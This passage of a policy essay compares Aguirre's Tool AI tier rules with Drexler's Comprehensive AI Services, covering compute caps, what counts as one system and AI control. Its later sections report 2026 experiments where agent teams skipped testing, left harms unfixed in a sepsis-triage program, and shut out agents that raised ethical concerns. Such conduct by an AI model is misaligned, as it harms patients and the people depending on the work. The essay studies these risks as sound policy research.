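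The difference over autonomy has larger practical effects. FLI puts o3 in the second tier, as a general and intelligent system that isn't autonomous. By the same reasoning, the chat version of GPT-6 Astra would also be in the second tier, but Aguirre's added words, "or can easily be made to perform", would move it to the third. In the month between the two documents, the rule became considerably stricter for the kind of passive expert system it was supposed to encourage.

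FLI's description of the top tier leaves out the essay's ambiguous "also", so its compute cap clearly covers every model.

The two documents also define Tool AI differently. FLI defines it as AI that people can control "with an assurance level commensurate with its Risk Tier". A fully autonomous, general and intelligent system would therefore be a tool if its developer had the required proofs. FLI's definition thus depends on proof of control, whereas CAIS relies mostly on limiting each service's task.

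FLI doesn't cite Drexler or mention CAIS. It compares its tiers to the five-tier American classification of drugs and to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. It cites a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues on quantitative guarantees and a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro on formal proofs. Aguirre also cites Dalrymple, in note 127, but for an earlier modular design that he lists next to CAIS.

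The briefing also contains a plausible source for the three properties. FLI quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" corresponds to autonomy, "outperform humans" to intelligence and "most economically valuable work" to generality. FLI doesn't say that it took the properties from this definition, but it could have done so without a theory of AI services.

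### Tegmark's talks on Tool AI

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, had campaigned for Tool AI for some months before the briefing. By October 2024 he was recommending it as an alternative to a race for AGI between the United States and China. He made the case again on 12 November at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in a talk that FLI later published as *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI* (Tegmark, 2024).

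Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that Tegmark told the audience AGI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". It describes AGI as smarter-than-human AI that can do virtually all tasks. Like the title of Aguirre's original target, this description covers intelligence and generality but leaves out autonomy. In a post from 23 November, reprinted in a Future of Life Institute newsletter, Tegmark also wrote that AGI would be so uncontrollable that China wouldn't want it either.

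Tegmark used the three properties later. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of another of his talks, lists domain intelligence, generality and autonomy as AI's three "superpowers". According to the summary, controllable tools have one or two of them, and AI with all three could replace people entirely. This is the at-most-two rule without the licences and exceptions. The talk appears to date from the 2025 conference, several months after the briefing and the essay.

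The briefing is therefore the earliest of these documents to set out all three properties clearly, though Tegmark may well have used them in talks before then. Bengio and colleagues' paper on Scientist AI, from the same month, makes its own argument about removing one of three ingredients and draws partly on earlier work by Tegmark. That makes Tegmark a likelier immediate source for the three-part scheme than Drexler. Drexler could still have influenced it indirectly, since he presented CAIS at an FLI workshop and Tegmark presumably knew about it.

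### Two proposals that draw the line elsewhere

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, would ban superintelligence and certain dangerous abilities, such as AI improving other AI or breaking out of its environment. It doesn't limit how many of the three properties a system may combine. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own proposal because one international body would carry out all frontier AI development. It also relies on outright prohibitions where he would use graduated duties. He endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

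In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object only to autonomy. They argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and they prefer agents that keep some human oversight. They would still worry about an unsupervised agent that was narrow and not very capable, while Aguirre might place no requirements on its developer. They would object less to a superhuman AI that only answers questions.

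Aguirre probably knew this paper too. One of his notes recommends a review of what "autonomous agent" means, "along with ethical arguments against building them", a description that fits this paper.

A person could support either proposal without having an opinion on CAIS. The argument from Mitchell's group depends only on the claim that autonomy brings risk, and the argument for banning superintelligence depends only on the claim that people couldn't control it. Many people wanted to restrict general or autonomous AI by early 2025, so a proposal that shares this aim with Drexler was not necessarily derived from his work.

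### What the citations can show

Aguirre's citation of CAIS shows that he knew about it by November 2023 and connected it with modular systems. This is much better evidence than his attendance at the 2019 workshop, but it doesn't prove where his idea came from, because authors often have an idea first and look for related work afterwards.

The lack of a citation to Comprehensive AI Services in FLI's briefing is weak evidence about where its proposal came from. The briefing is six pages long and has seven endnotes, most of which point to news stories, test results or companies' own statements. FLI had little reason to trace the history of an idea in a briefing for politicians.

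Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the three-property rule came from CAIS. If it did, there might be a 90 per cent chance that Aguirre would cite Drexler somewhere in the essay. If it didn't, there might still be a 70 per cent chance, because he discusses modular AI anyway. Suppose also that FLI would leave Drexler out of a short briefing 70 per cent of the time if the rule came from CAIS and 95 per cent of the time if it didn't. The new odds are

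(0.90 / 0.70) × (0.70 / 0.95) ≈ 0.95

or a probability of about 49 per cent, almost exactly where it started. These figures are invented, and the two documents aren't really independent, but any reasonable figures would give a similarly small change.

Aguirre cites Drexler where he recommends composite systems, but not where he introduces the triple intersection, defines the properties or justifies the tiers. If CAIS had been the basis of the rule, he would probably have cited Drexler in at least one of those places. The citation's move from the main text to a note is weaker evidence, because the March version has 153 notes and Aguirre may have wanted to make the main text easier to read.

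The essay's rule for components can't have come from FLI's briefing, which appeared more than a year later. The order in which the briefing and the final essay were published is weak evidence of which influenced the other, because Aguirre runs FLI, Tegmark commented on his manuscript, and either document could have been drafted long before it was published. Early drafts, letters or a direct statement from Aguirre or Tegmark would be much better evidence.

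Aguirre's idea that a powerful system should consist of limited parts probably owes something to CAIS and to the work of Dalrymple and Conjecture. The at-most-two rule for autonomy, generality and intelligence came later, with its own stated reasons, and nothing in either document links it to Drexler.

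## Where the two arguments agree and where they conflict

Aguirre's rule could depend on CAIS even if he didn't derive it from CAIS. One way to check is to compare the case for the rule if Drexler is wrong about services with the case for it if he is right.

### If services lose to agents

Drexler could be wrong in two ways. Companies might find that one general agent does the work of many services more cheaply, as Ngo expects, and merge the services. Or the services might stay separate but never work as well as a single agent.

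In both cases, a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would be as dangerous as before. People would still struggle to predict it, make it care about them or check its actions. None of the eight claims about the danger refers to services. Some would become more plausible if agents outperformed services, because companies would have more reason to replace staff with agents and to use agents to design better agents.

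The rule would require giving up more, though. *Keep the Future Human* promises that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. Part of that promise depends on composite systems, which would be less useful if Drexler were wrong, and the rest depends on human experts with better tools. Drexler makes the more ambitious claim that services could match an AGI agent at any task.

Aguirre's promise is also easier to keep because he doesn't want everything that AGI might offer. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) lists what people hope to get from superhuman AI. Aguirre thinks tools could provide many of these things, such as cures for diseases, though probably more slowly. He doubts that the world could manage a sudden arrival of nanotechnology or uploaded minds, and he thinks superhuman advice and planning would amount to AI telling people what to do.

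Aguirre accepts that delay would still harm some people. He argues that even if the world waits until AGI is safe, "almost everyone" will get the benefits. The exceptions would include people who die of a disease that AGI could have cured sooner.

How much tools have to provide depends on how dangerous AGI is. Let *B* be the benefits of AGI, *s* the share of them that tools could provide, *p* the chance that building AGI ends in catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. Leaving aside the tools' own risks, the rule is worth having if

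*s* > 1 − *pL* / *B*

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 100 and *L* is 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, tools need to provide only half the benefits to justify the rule. If it is 1 per cent, they need to provide 90 per cent. The more dangerous someone thinks AGI is, the less their support for the rule depends on Drexler being right that services can be nearly as good as agents.

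The rule would also be harder to enforce, because more companies and governments would be tempted to cheat. One that secretly built an agent would gain a bigger advantage over rivals that used only services.

### If services can do everything

If Drexler is right, banning AGI agents would sacrifice few of AI's benefits, because services could do the same work. The ban could still be useful, because Drexler expects people to build AGI agents unless somebody prevents it, even without a strong practical reason to do so. He also thinks advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

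Drexler's plan is a better argument against a ban. He would use the services' head start to build strong defences, which he thinks would let the world live with superintelligent agents that don't share human values. If those defences were crude, they might have to strictly limit what people could own or use. That could affect many more people than Aguirre's compute rules, which apply mainly to chipmakers and organisations with very large computing clusters.

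Drexler's defence also needs superintelligent services, while Aguirre would prohibit superintelligence until someone could guarantee control of it. Both agree that people can get most of AI's value without a self-improving general agent, and that people should keep the most important decisions. They disagree about how powerful the alternative may become. A ban on self-improving agents would not affect Drexler's services, but a ban on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence could cover them if a regulator treated the whole collection as one system.

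### What counts as one system

Suppose a hospital uses 30 AI services, including ones that read scans, schedule operations and order drugs. Each is strong in at most two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but together they can do expert work in many fields and act on the results, so the collection is plausibly strong in all three.

Drexler accepts that such a collection can be general. One service would coordinate the others and give users a single interface, so a doctor might not be able to tell the collection from a single agent.

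But he denies that it has to be one agent (section 6). A doctor who distrusts one service's diagnosis can ask a competing service, which she couldn't do with a single agent. Services can also have opposing jobs, such as proposing a treatment and looking for faults in it. There is no standard way to combine their separate goals into one goal for the whole.

This is a good reply to the fear that the collection will secretly pursue a plan of its own, but it doesn't address Aguirre's test, which depends on what a system can do. Thirty services with no common goal could still replace most of the hospital's staff, or act too quickly for anyone to check them.

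The risk tiers don't specify what a regulator should rate. There are at least three possibilities:

| What the regulator rates | Result for the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each trained model | All 30 services pass | A company could avoid the rule by dividing a general agent into parts |
| Everything one organisation runs | The collection is strong in all three properties | Unrelated tools count together, while services linked across two companies may escape |
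| Everything that contributes to one result | Reading a scan involves one service, but running a ward for a week may involve all 30 | Somebody has to trace every connection |

Rating only single models would be a mistake even by Drexler's account. He concedes that people could combine services to reproduce everything an AGI agent does, and that dangerous agent-like behaviour could also emerge by accident. He expects researchers to routinely see unwanted interactions between services and learn from them.

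Aguirre is less consistent about groups of AI systems. In *Close the Gates*, he warns that many expert-level systems running quickly in parallel and sharing what they know would probably amount to a superintelligence. Yet he expects a network of permitted systems to be more manageable than one giant network, even if together they became superhuman general AI.

His optimism depends partly on the network's most general and powerful parts not running much faster than human thought. His 2024 speed cap would have held a model to roughly a human pace, but his 2025 cap is 10,000 times higher. A model that answers without long reasoning could comply with the new cap while running thousands of times faster than a person, so this reason for optimism is now much weaker.

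### Strict control of the whole

*Keep the Future Human* argues that a powerful composite system would be "strictly controllable" only if people were closely involved in its work and made the key decisions themselves. Its developer would also have to guarantee limits on anything the system did on its own.

If doctors chose every treatment in the hospital, the collection of services would lose much of its autonomy and might be strong in only two of the three properties. The service that orders drugs would still act alone, so its developer would need to show that it very rarely makes a dangerous mistake.

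Thirty such guarantees would not be enough for the whole hospital. If each of *n* services has at most a probability *q* of causing a serious failure in a year, then

P(at least one service fails) ≤ *nq*

With *q* at 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.3 per cent for 30 services and 2 per cent for 200. This limit holds even if the failures are related, but it covers only failures that begin inside one service. For example, if the scheduler brings an operation forward after the drug service has ordered the anaesthetic for the original date, the patient will have no anaesthetic even though neither service failed.

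A safety case for the whole system would have to cover combinations of services. Thirty services form 435 pairs and 200 services form 19,900, not counting groups of three or more.

### Two hundred services under the compute cap

Aguirre is much more precise about compute. In his Appendix A, the compute used to train every model that contributes to an output counts towards the cap.

Suppose 200 companies each train one service from scratch with 10^25 FLOP. Each service is a hundred times below the cap of 10^27. If all 200 contribute to one answer, their training adds up to

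200 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^27 FLOP

The answer is therefore illegal, even though each service is legal on its own. An answer that used 100 services would be exactly at the cap, ignoring the much smaller amount of compute needed to run them.

The total also depends on how the system chooses its services. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it couldn't have affected the output. If a coordinating service calls all 200 services and keeps the best answer, all 200 count. If it uses a directory written by people and calls only three services, the total may need to include only those three and the coordinating service.

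Counting stops, as in the footbridge example, where a person significantly changes the input. Suppose 90 services produce a plan for a new hospital wing, an engineer substantially rewrites it, and the other 110 turn the new version into detailed drawings. The total for the drawings includes only the last 110 services, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still over the cap of 10^27. If the engineer steps in after the first 110 services instead, the total for the drawings falls to 9 × 10^26, but the plan is over the cap. The company therefore needs two rewrites, by the same engineer or by two different ones. With a rewrite after about every 70 services, each stage stays below the cap.

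People have to change the work itself to stop the count. Clicking "approve" wouldn't be enough, and choosing one of several finished designs probably wouldn't be either. If a developer trains several models and a person rejects all but one, Appendix A excludes the rejected models but still counts the one that was kept. Drexler often imagines people choosing among excellent options, which may be a sensible way to keep control but wouldn't help a company stay under the cap. The exception favours slower systems in which people rewrite the work between stages.

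The rule especially restricts services that build other services, which is how CAIS becomes general. Suppose each generation of a development service takes 10^26 FLOP to train and designs the next one without significant human changes. Cumulative compute reaches the cap at the tenth generation and exceeds it at the eleventh. Drexler thinks people could monitor basic AI research from outside without slowing it down, but under this rule they would have to make a significant change at least once every ten generations. Anyone who shares Aguirre's fear of rapid self-improvement would probably welcome that requirement.

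The exception would also be easy to abuse. A company could pay someone to rewrite a few paragraphs at each stage, and an inspector would have to decide whether the changes were significant. The total also doesn't show how dangerous a system is. A collection of 200 narrow services for weather forecasts and medical scans could exceed the cap, while a general agent trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would not.

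### How teams of agents behave

Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how AI systems behave when they divide work. Most of the agents were general language models with assigned jobs, so they resemble the services that companies can build today more than the specialised services Drexler expected.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

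No program could stay within both the limit on missed cases and the limit on spending. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing more cases and spending too much.

In each team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for the two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.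 Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict what a team will do on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix any harm they found. In a statistical model covering all five Claude models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, finding harm and trying to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

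This evidence is awkward for Drexler. The agents tended to keep to their assigned tasks, as he would want services to do, and this was partly what caused the harm. A collection of well-behaved services can evidently be unsafe even if it never becomes an agent with its own goals. Drexler would add critics to catch such problems, but reviews by other agents didn't reliably fix them, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. However, these reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, so the experiment didn't test the more varied critics he recommends.

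The results support Aguirre's demand for a safety case that covers the whole system. They also weaken his hope that a network of parts will be easier to manage than one large model.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. A service with that job would need a broad view of the work and authority over the other services, much like the overseer that Ngo thinks CAIS would need. Giving the job to a person instead would fit Aguirre's idea of strict control, but the system would have to work slowly enough for that person to follow.

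Dividing the work can also make AI systems more effective. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In simulated consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, and the others ignored those agents and then left them off later emails. The business scores support Drexler's claim that divided systems can compete with unified ones, although part of the teams' advantage may come from behaving less ethically.

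The ethical gap isn't inevitable. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared from the consultancy and sepsis tasks, though not from the news recommender. They found no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT models.

Poor coordination can also make a team much less effective. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams that had one agent per user. When researchers had to share a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

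These results favour Ngo's view that coordination is a serious problem for services, but better organisation helped a great deal. In a test of booking urgent patients into a full clinic, extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. Coordination might also be easier for Drexler's services, because those working on a bridge would share one client, while these agents served users with competing requests.

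Teams of agents have also done advanced mathematics. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A regulator who rated each agent separately could miss what such a team can do.

Drexler also wants services to have different information and histories, so that they don't all make the same mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between services. In some groups, all nine agents received the same random number, and in others each agent received a different one. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity.

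Suppose ten agents each send one request to one of two services, and each service can handle five requests. If all ten agents follow the same coin toss, they choose the same service and five requests fail. If each agent tosses its own coin, about 1.2 requests fail on average.

Aguirre's compute cap could make services less varied, because it gives developers a reason to adapt them all from one base model. Different instructions and data would add some variety, but the services would probably still share many of that model's faults.
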